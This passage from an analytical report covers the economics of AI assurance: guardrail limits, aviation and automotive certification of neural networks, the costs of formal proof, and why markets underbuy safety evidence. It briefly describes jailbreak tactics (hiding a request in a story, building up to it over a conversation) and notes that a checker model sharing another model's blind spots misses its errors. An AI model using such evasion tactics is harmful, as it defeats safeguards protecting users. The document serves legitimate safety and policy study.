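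*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the text $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". For any large $n$, this is true of infinitely many texts, but no sound proof checker can confirm it for even one. If a checker could, a program could try every text and every proof until the checker confirmed the statement for some text, and then output that text. The program would consist of a fixed part and the number $n$, which takes about 30 bits when $n$ is a billion. It would therefore be much shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts the confirmed statement that every program that outputs this text is longer than $n$ bits.

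Vassilev applies this to the prompts that a policy blocks and concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement concerns the length of programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt gets past the guardrails, and the prompts in the proof are ones that the policy blocks by definition. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is also a counterexample, since it is finite and no prompt can evade it. That guardrail is useless, so the interesting claim would be that any guardrail that admits useful prompts must also admit some harmful ones, but the theorem doesn't show this.

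The practical evidence for NIST's advice is better. Vassilev gives the example of a user who asks how people break the encryption banks use. The user could want history, an academic discussion or instructions for an attack, and it may be impossible to tell which from the words alone. Attackers can also hide a request in a story or build up to it gradually over a conversation. Vassilev cites recent experiments in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

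NIST recommends continuous red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also recommends that developers update the guardrails after each discovery and that organisations prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. In the chatbot case, a programme that cost $5 million a year and prevented a tenth of the remaining $99.5 million of harm would save almost twice its price. However, the operator has to pay for that programme every year, but pays only once for the gateway's proof, which still holds after a successful jailbreak.

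### Why buyers decline

Most of the sales conversations described in Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* end without a project. The article argues that buyers weigh costs against benefits fairly sensibly, and that for most proposed projects the costs are greater. It rejects the idea that engineers avoid proofs out of ignorance or conservatism. This is one company's experience, but Galois sells formal methods, so it has an interest in concluding the opposite.

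A few tests can find a few bugs on the first day, while a proof project may spend months on definitions and minor lemmas before it establishes anything the client wants. Clients would ask Galois what a certain budget could buy, and sometimes it would cover only some definitions. When Galois then suggested four times as much time and eight times as much money, most clients didn't call back. Costs were also hard to predict. For a cryptographic library at Amazon, Galois proved a result for fixed key sizes and then for keys of any size. The two results sounded nearly identical, but the second took almost as much additional work as the first.

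AI has weakened these objections since 2024, because a proof that takes days instead of months delivers its benefit early. Companies had already found ways around them. Wayne, in *Business Case for Formal Methods*, recommends checking the design before anyone writes code, when errors cost little to fix. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022), which describes Galois's own approach, favours verifying small, self-contained parts that are vulnerable or critical to security. Galois's work on s2n, a library for encrypted connections, began with two basic cryptographic components before moving on to the protocol.

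Other objections have little to do with the price of a proof. Many of Galois's potential clients had no proper test suite, and writing more tests would have helped them more than a theorem. Clients also had trouble understanding what they were buying. The Amazon proofs came with a list of 30 or 40 caveats. Galois describes how such caveats disappear as the result passes from engineers to managers to the publicity team, until the company announces that its system has no bugs. A buyer who believes that will overestimate $p_s$, and may cut back on the monitoring that deals with $p_r$.

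Training is a further cost, and was a major theme in the *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, which covered 31 people at nine American aerospace organisations. The organisers chose people who had experience of formal methods or a known interest in them, so less interested engineers may have different objections.

The hardest objection to overcome is that many developers have already accepted the cost of bugs. Galois found this even among makers of high-assurance systems. One manufacturer believed its product was already more reliable than competitors' and that further reliability wouldn't win any sales, so a better proof tool was worth nothing to it. It did want help with compliance testing, because it had to write millions of tests by hand and couldn't sell the product without them.

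## How do safety-critical industries decide which systems need proof?

Aircraft makers, carmakers and railways grade each function by the harm its failure could cause, and the grade determines how much evidence the developer must produce. They rarely calculate whether a particular proof is worth its price. Most of these grading schemes let the developer choose between proof and testing, so even the software that flies an airliner doesn't need a proof. For trained networks, there is mostly no accepted way yet to meet the requirements of the highest grades.

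### From hazard to integrity level

An integrity level is a grade based on how bad a failure would be. It determines how much evidence a safety standard requires. Suppose a small neural network uses readings from several probes in an airliner's tanks to estimate how much fuel is left. The engineers start with a hazard analysis, listing the ways this function could fail and the consequences of each. If the display goes blank, the crew notice and land early. If it shows too little fuel, they may divert unnecessarily. If it shows too much and nothing else warns them, the engines could stop over an ocean and everyone on board could die.

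Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard for airborne software with five assurance levels. The worst effect a failure could have determines the level. The fuel function gets level A, the highest.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
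| B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | No requirement |

The rates apply to the failure as a whole, including broken probes and wiring. Nobody can measure whether software meets the strictest rate. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have one such failure every 67 years on average, and it would have to fly for 200 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is met. DO-178C therefore specifies how carefully people must write and check the software instead of setting a failure rate for it, on the assumption that more careful work leaves fewer dangerous errors.

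The design of the aircraft can lower the level required of the network. If the engineers add a simple low-fuel warning with its own sensors, the crew will run out of fuel unknowingly only if both the network's estimate and the warning fail. The industry's guidelines then allow level A for the warning and level C for the network, provided that a wrong estimate alone would be classified as no worse than "major". Level A evidence usually costs much less to produce for a simple warning than for a network.

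The scheme depends on the hazard analysis. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had graded unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed that pilots would counter it within seconds. The software met its specification, so a proof against that specification would have succeeded.

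### What a proof can replace

The higher levels in the table require more tests. Suppose a program issues a warning only if six conditions are all true. One test can exercise every statement, and two can exercise both outcomes of the decision. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least seven tests. Level A also requires people other than the developers to check 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 18 of 69 at level B.

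There seems to be no good public measurement of what it costs to move software up one level. The number of objectives more than doubles from D to C and hardly changes from C to A, but this count leaves out the extra tests and independent checks required at the highest levels. The seL4 team found that proof cost less than traditional high-assurance certification, which suggests that proof is most cost-competitive at levels A and B, where it can replace the most work.

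DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aircraft software standard DO-178C, allows a proof to replace many reviews, as well as tests of individual pieces of code. The developer must use a method that never accepts a false property as true, and must justify every assumption. For example, the developer could prove that an aircraft's fuel program raises an alarm whenever any probe gives a physically impossible reading, instead of testing a sample of such readings.

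A proof doesn't run the code, so it produces no record of which lines ran. The developer has to show instead that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or leftover code. The developer always has to run some tests on the real hardware too, because a proof about the program assumes that the processor behaves as described. Airbus used proofs in place of unit tests for some of the A380's software before DO-333 existed.

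DO-333 is optional at every level. A developer who prefers to test can reach level A without proving anything, and many do.

### Why a trained network doesn't fit

DO-178C assumes that engineers write requirements and turn each one into code, so reviewers of ordinary software can trace every line back to a requirement. Cofer (2023) explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that this assumption fails for trained networks because no individual weight or neuron represents a deliberate design choice.

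Cofer, who works at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, says that measuring test coverage is useless because a network reaches 100% too easily. The program that runs a ReLU network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, with a comparison to decide whether each neuron is on or off. A single input that turns some neurons on and others off can exercise every line and both outcomes of the comparison. That one test would meet the coverage rule for level A without showing whether the training data left out a dangerous case.

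George Pappas, an engineer who chaired a US National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems, contrasts the 95% or 97% performance that satisfies machine-learning researchers with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety engineers want (National Academies, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*). The two figures aren't directly comparable. A camera system that classifies ten frames a second with 97% accuracy gets 1,080 frames wrong every hour, but most of those errors are harmless if the system combines many frames before it acts. Errors become dangerous when one cause, such as low sun, makes the system wrong for several seconds in a row.

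One of the two starting points Cofer proposes is level D, where DO-178C already treats software largely as a black box and sets few requirements for its internal structure. The developer might only need to add the intended operating conditions, the training and verification data, and a basic description of the network.

The other is with simple networks, at any level up to A. These have a few sensor inputs with known minimum and maximum values, which excludes anything that processes images. The developer would have to show that training had introduced no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense data.

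Exhaustive testing is sometimes possible for such a network. Cofer suggests rounding the inputs to values from the training data. If a network has five inputs and the software rounds each to one of 100 values, the network can receive only 10 billion combinations. A computer testing a million per second would check them all in under three hours, and the result would be as good as a proof. With 12 inputs, the same check would take about 30 billion years, so the developer would need a neural network verifier or a simpler design.

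Cofer also describes two projects with networks that keep aircraft apart. In one, engineers used the verifier Marabou to prove that a Boeing network always turns the aircraft away from a dangerously close one flying in the same direction. They also found that the network doesn't turn the aircraft away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. In the other project, a monitor compared the network's flight plan with one from a simpler backup planner and chose between them. The engineers also tested this setup with a deliberately defective network. This is the same arrangement as the fuel warning, because most of the safety evidence concerns the monitor and the backup.

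### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing guidance for learned components. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says that the assurance effort should match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. It asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and check that the trained model generalises and is robust.

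EASA also sorts AI into levels 0 to 3 by the role of the human. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it acts under supervision, and at level 3 it may act with little or no human involvement. These levels are easy to confuse with integrity levels, but a system at a low level can still cause a catastrophe, for example if a level 1 assistant gives a pilot a wrong fuel figure.

According to a rule in the same paper, a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a developer could use an unapproved language model to write a proof, because a proof checker verifies every step. The checker would need approval, and people would still have to review the specification.

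In a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could help meet EASA's objectives. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. The engineers used statistics to check data quality and formal methods to check the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity means the output only moves one way as an input rises, so more wear never leads to a longer predicted life. They also assessed how well the methods scale.

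EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives. The report doesn't recommend any particular method or tool. Collins had a commercial interest, since one of its stated goals was to position itself as a leader in the field. The study makes a good case that a regulator could accept evidence from formal methods for a modest network, but it doesn't say how much evidence would be enough.

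This question is still open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for defining a system's operating conditions, but that there is no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods meet them. A developer could therefore pay for proofs and then learn that the regulator wants something else. EASA encourages early technical discussions to avoid this.

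EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March, EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of September 2026, and a second proposal was to adapt the rules to each area of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a new draft of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and level 3 systems.

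The aviation industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. In Cofer's outline of an earlier draft, the developer first manages the data and trains the model, then verifies the trained model for unintended behaviour. The developer next turns the model into software by traditional methods and shows that the software keeps the model's properties on the real hardware. This last step matters for proofs because the network a verifier analyses may differ slightly from the one that runs on the aircraft.

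The committee has existed since 2019. It opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. The document was still a draft at the start of December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of 31 December. Supporting papers on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. Even if the committee meets its December target, applicants and regulators will need time to agree on what counts as enough evidence.

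### Cars, factories, railways and medical devices

Other industries grade by consequence too, but they treat proof differently.

| Sector and standard | Grades, lowest to highest | Formal methods at the highest grade | Learned components at the highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: ISO 26262 | A to D | Recommended | No fixed ban; ISO/PAS 8800 guides the safety argument |
| Industrial equipment: IEC 61508 | 1 to 4 | Highly recommended | Advises against AI that corrects faults |
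| Process plants: IEC 61511 | 1 to 4 | Not required | Does not consider neural networks |
| Rail: EN 50128 | 1 to 4 | Highly recommended | Advises against AI that corrects faults |
| Medical devices: IEC 62304 | A to C | Absent | No ban; the regulator decides on the device |

Carmakers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and how hard the harm is to avoid (1 to 3). The industry's standard uses a table, but adding the scores gives the same answer: 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Suppose a car brakes fully for no reason on a motorway. The crash could kill someone (3), cars are often on motorways (4), and the driver behind can hardly avoid it (3), so the function is level D. If engineers limit false braking to a fraction of a second, more drivers can avoid a collision, and the level falls to C.

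ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of individual pieces of software at levels C and D, but it recommends tests based on the requirements more strongly, and at every level. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approach to AI. Regulators have also written something like a driving test for some functions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a United Nations regulation on automatic lane keeping, under which a car must pass a set of scenarios before approval. The study points out that test tracks alone can't cover enough variations in weather and traffic, so simulations are needed too.

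Several of the other standards are based on IEC 61508, which gives no recommendation on formal proof at level 1, recommends it at levels 2 and 3, and highly recommends it at level 4. A developer may omit a highly recommended technique but has to justify the omission to the assessor. From level 2 up, the standard also advises against using AI to correct faults while a system is running. Because that advice addresses only this use and was written before modern neural networks, it doesn't settle whether a small, fixed, proven network would be acceptable.

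Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants such as refineries, doesn't consider neural networks in safety systems. They instead draw on three newer documents, including ISO/PAS 8800, that recommend formal methods for high-risk uses of machine learning. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks that control equipment such as cooling towers.

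The process these documents recommend needs at least three specialists. A safety engineer states a requirement, for example, that a temperature must never exceed 60°C. A control engineer turns it into limits on the system, and a formal-methods expert turns those limits into a property that a verifier can check. Fink and colleagues write that the three often misunderstand one another and have to repeat the process several times. Their wages for those meetings can exceed the computing bill for verifying a small network.

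Railways have the longest record of using proof in practice. EN 50128 highly recommends formal proof at levels 3 and 4, and its 2023 successor, EN 50716, keeps the same scale. When the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998, its supplier had proved the safety-critical software correct with the B method and dropped unit tests of the proved parts. Train control suits proof unusually well because a specification such as "two trains never occupy the same section of track" is short, and a train can nearly always stop safely.

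Medical software is at the other extreme. Under IEC 62304, software that could contribute to a death or serious injury is in class C, the highest, which would include the software in the infusion pump described earlier. The manufacturer must document the design, the tests and the measures that control each risk, but the standard doesn't mention formal proof among these requirements, so the proof that the pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams would be voluntary.

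Learned components are common in medicine. According to the National Academies study, these components usually advise a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient. This lets regulators approve networks that nobody could prove correct, but it assumes that the doctor will notice the mistakes. The study observes that most safety-critical engineering instead requires a system to be safe without a person to catch its errors.

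### How much proof has reached real products?

Safety-critical industries have little evidence to help them decide which learned components need proof. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 papers, selected from 916 found in four academic libraries, on experiments published between 2020 and mid-2025. The experiments deal with small and medium-sized networks, and many use narrow benchmarks without any real-world test. In nearly all of them, the researchers verified a network only after training it, although checks during training could have corrected the errors they found.

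The review's goal was to identify the domains where formal methods have succeeded, but it mostly lists kinds of network, such as controllers (11 studies) and perception networks (5), rather than products in service. The collision-avoidance flight test with a backup planner is the closest to real use. The only chatbot study checks whether a conversation follows a fixed protocol, and it relies on software to first turn each message into structured data. Only seven of the 46 papers fully discuss their own limitations.

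Newcomb and Ochoa's search excluded papers that weren't peer reviewed or didn't mention testing or traditional verification. A manufacturer that verifies a network for an internal safety case may never publish the work, so the 46 papers measure academic interest and can't show how often industry uses proof. Still, if the field had many certified products, the papers would probably mention more of them.

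Lack of demand is only one reason. Collins Aerospace (2026) lists scalability and tools designed for experts among the barriers to adoption. The National Academies found that, as of the end of 2024, verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the best perception models. Verifiers have improved since then, but the CIFAR-100 images in their annual competition have only 1,024 pixels, and a two-megapixel car camera produces about 2,000 times as many.

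The National Academies also doubt that verifiers are proving the most useful property. Robustness to small pixel changes protects against an attacker, but most failures on the road come from changes such as snow or fog, which nobody can describe as small changes to each pixel. Researchers are trying to train a second network to generate realistic weather images, then verify the first network against every image the second can produce. The guarantee then depends on how realistic those images are. For foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, the Academies consider it infeasible to scale up existing verification methods to give meaningful safety guarantees.

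### Who pays in regulated industries?

The company that wants to sell the product pays for most of the evidence and passes the cost on to its customers through the price. The $1.5 million guarantee for the collision-avoidance network would add $300 to the price of each aircraft in a fleet of 5,000, or $3,000 in a fleet of 500. Because every competitor has to meet the same standard, none can undercut the others by leaving the evidence out.

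In aviation, a supplier usually produces the evidence for its own equipment and recovers the cost when it sells to the aircraft maker. Airlines then pay more for aircraft and pass the cost on to passengers in ticket prices. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) charges applicants for its reviews. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally doesn't charge American manufacturers to certify a design, so taxpayers and passengers fund its work, partly through ticket taxes. But the FAA delegates many checks to people employed by the manufacturer, which moves part of the cost back to the applicant and gives the checkers a reason to please their employer.

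Carmakers and their suppliers share the cost of meeting ISO 26262 and pass it on to buyers. In Europe, the manufacturer also pays an approval authority and a testing organisation before it can sell a new model. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and pay no approval fee. Taxpayers fund the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which mostly acts on problems that appear later.

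A maker of industrial safety equipment typically hires a certification company and includes the fee in the price. A plant owner who buys the equipment also pays for an assessment of the complete installation, because a certified valve and a certified controller can still be unsafe when combined. Railway suppliers pay independent assessors and pass the cost on to the railway in the contract price. The state often subsidises the railway, in which case taxpayers bear much of the cost.

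The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges more for stricter reviews of medical devices. In the 2025 fiscal year, its standard fee was $540,783 for full approval, the route for the riskiest devices, and $24,335 for the usual route for devices that resemble one already on sale. The first fee is about 22 times the second, and neither covers clinical trials or engineering, which often cost far more. Patients, insurers and public health services eventually pay these costs through the price of the device.

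These figures show who pays for safety evidence in general, but none of them separates out the cost of formal proof. The same parties would probably pay for a proof, since it replaces other evidence in the same application.

### Victims, investigators and licences

The arrangement works partly because failures in these industries are hard to ignore. A plane crash or a fatal overdose has identifiable victims, whose families have a strong reason to find out what happened. In aviation and rail, official investigators look into the cause and publish their findings so that other manufacturers can correct the same mistake. The National Academies want a similar system for machine learning, in which an independent, publicly funded body would receive reports of crashes and near misses and publish regular analyses. They also want manufacturers to be required to fix deployed systems once the cause is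 known.

Regulators can also withhold permission to sell or operate the product. This gives a manufacturer a reason to pay for evidence even if it expects to bear little of the cost of an accident. A regulator's influence depends on when it gets involved. According to a National Academies study, the FAA usually joins early in the development of a safety system, while NHTSA more often joins near the end, when changes cost more. The study recommends shifting from investigating safety after accidents to requiring manufacturers to demonstrate it before wide use.

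American carmakers sell cars without advance approval, although NHTSA can order a recall and crashes have known victims. The hiring filter from the earlier example faces even less of this pressure, because an applicant it wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake and no accident investigator will examine it.

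## Why might markets buy too little assurance?

An aviation regulator can keep an aircraft on the ground until its maker has produced enough evidence that it is safe. Most AI systems can be released without anyone's permission, so developers and their customers decide how much assurance to buy. They have reason to buy too little when other people bear most of the harm, when customers can't tell good evidence from bad, or when competitors can use the results without paying. But low sales alone don't prove that a market is failing, because many guarantees cost more than they would save.

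### How little is too little?

By the rule given earlier, a guarantee is worth its price to society as a whole when the expected harm it prevents, $p_s L$, exceeds its extra cost, $C$. The internalised share, written $\theta$, is the fraction of the total harm from a failure that the party deploying the system has to bear, whether through compensation, fines or lost customers. A deployer that considers only its own losses buys the guarantee when $\theta p_s L > C$. The market therefore goes wrong when

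$$\theta\,p_s L < C < p_s L.$$

The guarantee for the hiring filter falls in this range if the employer bears only 5% of the harm. A proof about a general chatbot's replies falls outside it because $p_s L$ is close to zero, so customers are right not to buy it.

Cheaper proofs narrow the range of cases in which markets buy too little assurance. In the chatbot example, a proof of the software gateway prevented $500,000 of expected harm a year for a one-off $12,875. An operator that bore 3% of the harm would save $15,000 in the first year, so it would buy the proof out of self-interest. When a proof had to be written by hand, it cost $1.01 million, and the same operator would have needed 67 years to recover its money.

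### Harm to outsiders, and firms too small to pay for it

Outsiders at risk of harm could pay for the precaution themselves, a standard reply among economists that goes back to Ronald Coase, but they may struggle to organize this. In the hiring example, 400 applicants each face a 5% chance of losing $5,000. The guarantee is worth $250 to each of them, and $100 from each would cover its $40,000 price. But the applicants don't know one another, most don't know that the filter exists, and each would do best by letting the others pay. Bargaining works much better when the customer is also the likely victim. A hospital that would be sued over a faulty infusion pump can refuse to buy one without evidence that it is safe.

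A more practical reply is that companies have a reputation to protect. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the UK's technology ministry, found that most companies that buy AI assurance do so mainly for this reason. Lost customers count towards $\theta$, so a company can have a strong incentive to check its systems even if no court would fine it. But customers can punish only failures they notice and can trace to the company. DSIT adds that consumers worry about a limited range of risks, so businesses can't tell clearly from their purchases which risks to reduce.

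A company that is legally liable for all the harm it causes may still bear only part of it, because it can't pay more than it has. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells an AI agent that has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm, and a $100,000 guarantee would prevent it. The expected harm is $500,000. But the start-up can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000, and it declines the guarantee. Its internalised share of the harm is 4%, however strict the law is. Shavell pointed out that these firms also take up dangerous activities too readily, because they keep the profits but can't pay for the worst losses.

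A start-up's customers may have more to lose than it does. A bank with billions in assets can demand evidence that the start-up's AI agent is safe before connecting it to the bank's accounts, and the law can require the start-up to carry insurance. But the bank will demand enough evidence only if it would bear most of the harm itself. Large companies also face Shavell's judgment-proof problem when the possible harm exceeds their assets, and a big enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets.

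### Buyers who can't judge the evidence

George Akerlof explained in 1970 why a market for used cars can fill up with bad ones. The same reasoning applies to AI products. Suppose half the developers are careful. A careful developer's product costs $80,000 to make and is worth $110,000 to a buyer, while a careless developer's product costs $30,000 and is worth $40,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $75,000. At that price the careful developers lose $5,000 on every sale and leave the market. Buyers then expect careless products, and the price falls to $40,000. Each sale now creates $10,000 of value instead of the $30,000 a careful product would have created.

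According to Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, AI vendors cannot credibly distinguish good systems from weak ones, and buyers have no reliable independent way to know whether a product will perform as promised. Resaro sells assurance, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way.

Independent inspectors could certify products, but buyers would then have to judge the inspectors, so there can be a lemons problem among inspectors as well as products. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that the quality of assurance services on the British market is unclear. Some certificates of competence exist, but no organisation accredited by the national accreditation body issues them. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

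Certificates are also expensive. The UK government cites a 2021 survey of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying computer security. Certification took six months to a year on average, and the cost kept many firms out. Buyers may then be unable to tell a careful small developer from a careless one.

A machine-checked proof solves part of this problem, because the buyer can run the proof checker, or pay someone to run it, without trusting the seller's competence or honesty. But a buyer has to understand the specification to tell a valuable theorem from a nearly worthless one. Few of Balancer's depositors could have seen that its proofs didn't cover rounding errors.

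### Tools and knowledge that everyone can use

Some of the most useful work in formal verification helps many companies at once. Suppose a complete formal description of a processor costs $2 million to write and would save each of 100 companies $50,000. Together they would save $5 million, but no single company would pay $2 million to save $50,000. Knowledge about failures has the same problem. A developer that publishes the details of a new way it has found for agents to misbehave helps its competitors and may also embarrass itself.

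A large enough user may pay anyway. If one cloud provider would save $3 million by using the processor description, it has reason to fund the whole project, and smaller companies can then use the description for free. Amazon pays staff to develop Dafny, a programming language for verified software that anyone can use. Companies can also form a consortium, or a vendor can keep the tool private and charge for it. Charging brings in money but shuts out users who could have benefited at almost no extra cost, and outsiders have a harder time finding mistakes in a private tool.

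### How effort falls with the internalised share

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, combine harm to outsiders and free riding in one short model. Let $A$ be the amount of work that companies give to AI agents. Let $\tau$ measure how well the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1, and let $s$ be the share of their work that someone reliably verifies. The harmful output is then

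$$X = (1-\tau)(1-s)A.$$

For example, with a million tasks, $\tau = 0.95$ and $s = 0.6$, 20,000 tasks are both misaligned and unverified. Each company chooses an amount of verification effort $v$ at a cost $\kappa(v)$, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The companies' combined effort raises $s$, because it produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use.

Let $b$ be the harm that society avoids from one more unit of effort. A planner who counted everyone's losses would add effort until the next unit cost as much as it saved, which means $\kappa'(v) = b$. A company that bears only a share $\theta$ of the harm stops earlier, when

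$$\kappa'(v) = \theta b.$$

Because $\kappa'$ rises with $v$, any share below 1 leads to less effort than the planner would choose. If the share falls to zero, so does the effort.

If the cost of effort is quadratic, with $\kappa(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}cv^2$, the next unit of effort costs $cv$. The planner therefore chooses the best level, $v = b/c$, and the company chooses $v = \theta b/c$, which is a fraction $\theta$ of that level.

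For example, suppose effort is the number of properties a company proves about its software, and each proof prevents $20,000 of expected harm. The company proves the easiest properties first, so the tenth costs about $2,000 to prove and the hundredth about $20,000, which corresponds to $c = \$200$.

| Internalised share | Properties proved | Cost | Harm prevented | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
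| 100% | 100 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 50% | 50 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| 20% | 20 | $40,000 | $400,000 | $360,000 |
| 5% | 5 | $2,500 | $100,000 | $97,500 |
| 0% | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A company that bears half the harm does only half the assurance work, but society still gets three-quarters of the possible net gain, because the properties the company skips are the expensive ones. A company that bears a share $\theta$ of the harm loses society a fraction $(1-\theta)^2$ of the net gain. A moderately low share is therefore less damaging than it sounds, but a share of 5% loses about 90% of the gain.

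### What the result depends on

Catalini and colleagues conclude that companies do too little, assuming only that each unit of effort costs more than the last. The quadratic cost is needed only for the exact proportion. If the cost rose with the cube of effort, a company with a 5% share would do 22% of the best amount. If the guarantee is all or nothing, as it was for the hiring filter, an employer buys the whole guarantee when its share is above the break-even point and none of it otherwise.

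The shortfall also depends on rising costs. If AI could prove all 100 properties for $100 each, a company with a 5% share, which would gain $1,000 from each proof, would buy all of them and the shortfall would disappear. This could happen with simple properties such as the absence of crashes, but it is much less likely where each new property needs weeks of expert thought.

In the model, one company's effort protects everyone, so full liability for the harm its own agents cause doesn't bring a company's $\theta$ to 1. Suppose ten equal companies each have this liability, and one builds a tool that reduces harm equally at all ten. That company gets back only a tenth of the benefit and, with a quadratic cost, does a tenth of the best amount of work. Full liability is enough for a proof about the company's own gateway, because that proof helps no other company's agents. The model therefore gives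 a stronger reason to worry about underinvestment in shared tools and research than in proofs of a single company's software.

Two other simplifications affect how the result applies to real systems. The formula treats verified work as harmless, although every proof leaves some risk. It also treats the amount of deployment as fixed when a company chooses how much to check, but a real company facing large losses might deploy fewer agents instead of checking more. Because the argument is theoretical, $\theta$ would still have to be measured in a particular industry to know how large the shortfall is there.

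### Is human checking the bottleneck?

The wider argument of Catalini and colleagues is that AI makes it cheap to do work but not to check it. They model the cost of checking a task as

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S},$$

where $w$ is the checker's wage, $t$ is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, and $S$ is the checker's experience. A person can judge a chatbot's reply in seconds, but may need ten years to find out whether an investment in a start-up was wise. More computing power lowers the cost of doing both tasks without shortening the ten years.

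They also expect experience to become scarcer. Junior analysts and programmers learn by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, fewer people will become expert enough to check it. Using one AI model to check another doesn't fully solve this, because similar models make similar mistakes. Suppose a model gets 1% of tasks wrong. A checker that misses a tenth of those errors lets through one bad result per thousand tasks. If the checker makes similar mistakes to the model and misses nine-tenths, it lets through nine, and a company may believe it has solved the problem.

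Machine-checked proof avoids that problem because the proof checker doesn't share the model's blind spots. Catalini and colleagues themselves list mathematical proofs, along with protein folding, as examples of "easy verification", where checking an answer takes much less work than understanding how the AI found it.

They go further and argue that people can safely automate a task even if a full specification would be impossibly expensive to write, as long as they can check the result. That works for a picture that someone can look at, but not for formal verification, which can't start without a specification. Proof reduces the human work but doesn't remove it, as the review of the Signal library's specifications showed. Proof therefore weakens the bottleneck argument considerably for cryptography and access control, but hardly at all for investment advice or a chatbot's replies, which have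 no such specification.

### Evidence from buyers and sellers

The available studies of demand cover AI assurance in general, including audits, risk assessments, red-teaming and certification. None measures demand for formal proof separately, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

The UK government commissioned the most detailed study. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* puts the industry's contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion and concludes that both supply and demand are below their potential. It names four barriers, which are information asymmetries (Akerlof's problem), positive externalities (including both free riding and protection for outsiders), uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. It doesn't list Shavell's problem of firms too small to pay for the harm they cause.

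Frontier Economics derived these barriers partly from economic theory, so the list doesn't independently confirm the theory. DSIT adds some direct evidence from a survey of 1,347 business leaders. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing British rules. While 98% knew about risk assessments, only 35% had heard of red-teaming. Some companies also said they didn't understand the regulations well, and 31% of respondents said the lack of internationally standard terms made assurance harder to understand. These answers fit the barriers of uncertainty and poor coordination.

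DSIT estimates that possible spending on assurance exceeds the industry's turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. This range measures how much more the industry might sell, not how much harm the extra assurance would prevent. Of the industry's 524 suppliers, 225 are AI developers and only 84 specialise in assurance. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a developer seeking a profit, even though developers know their own systems best.

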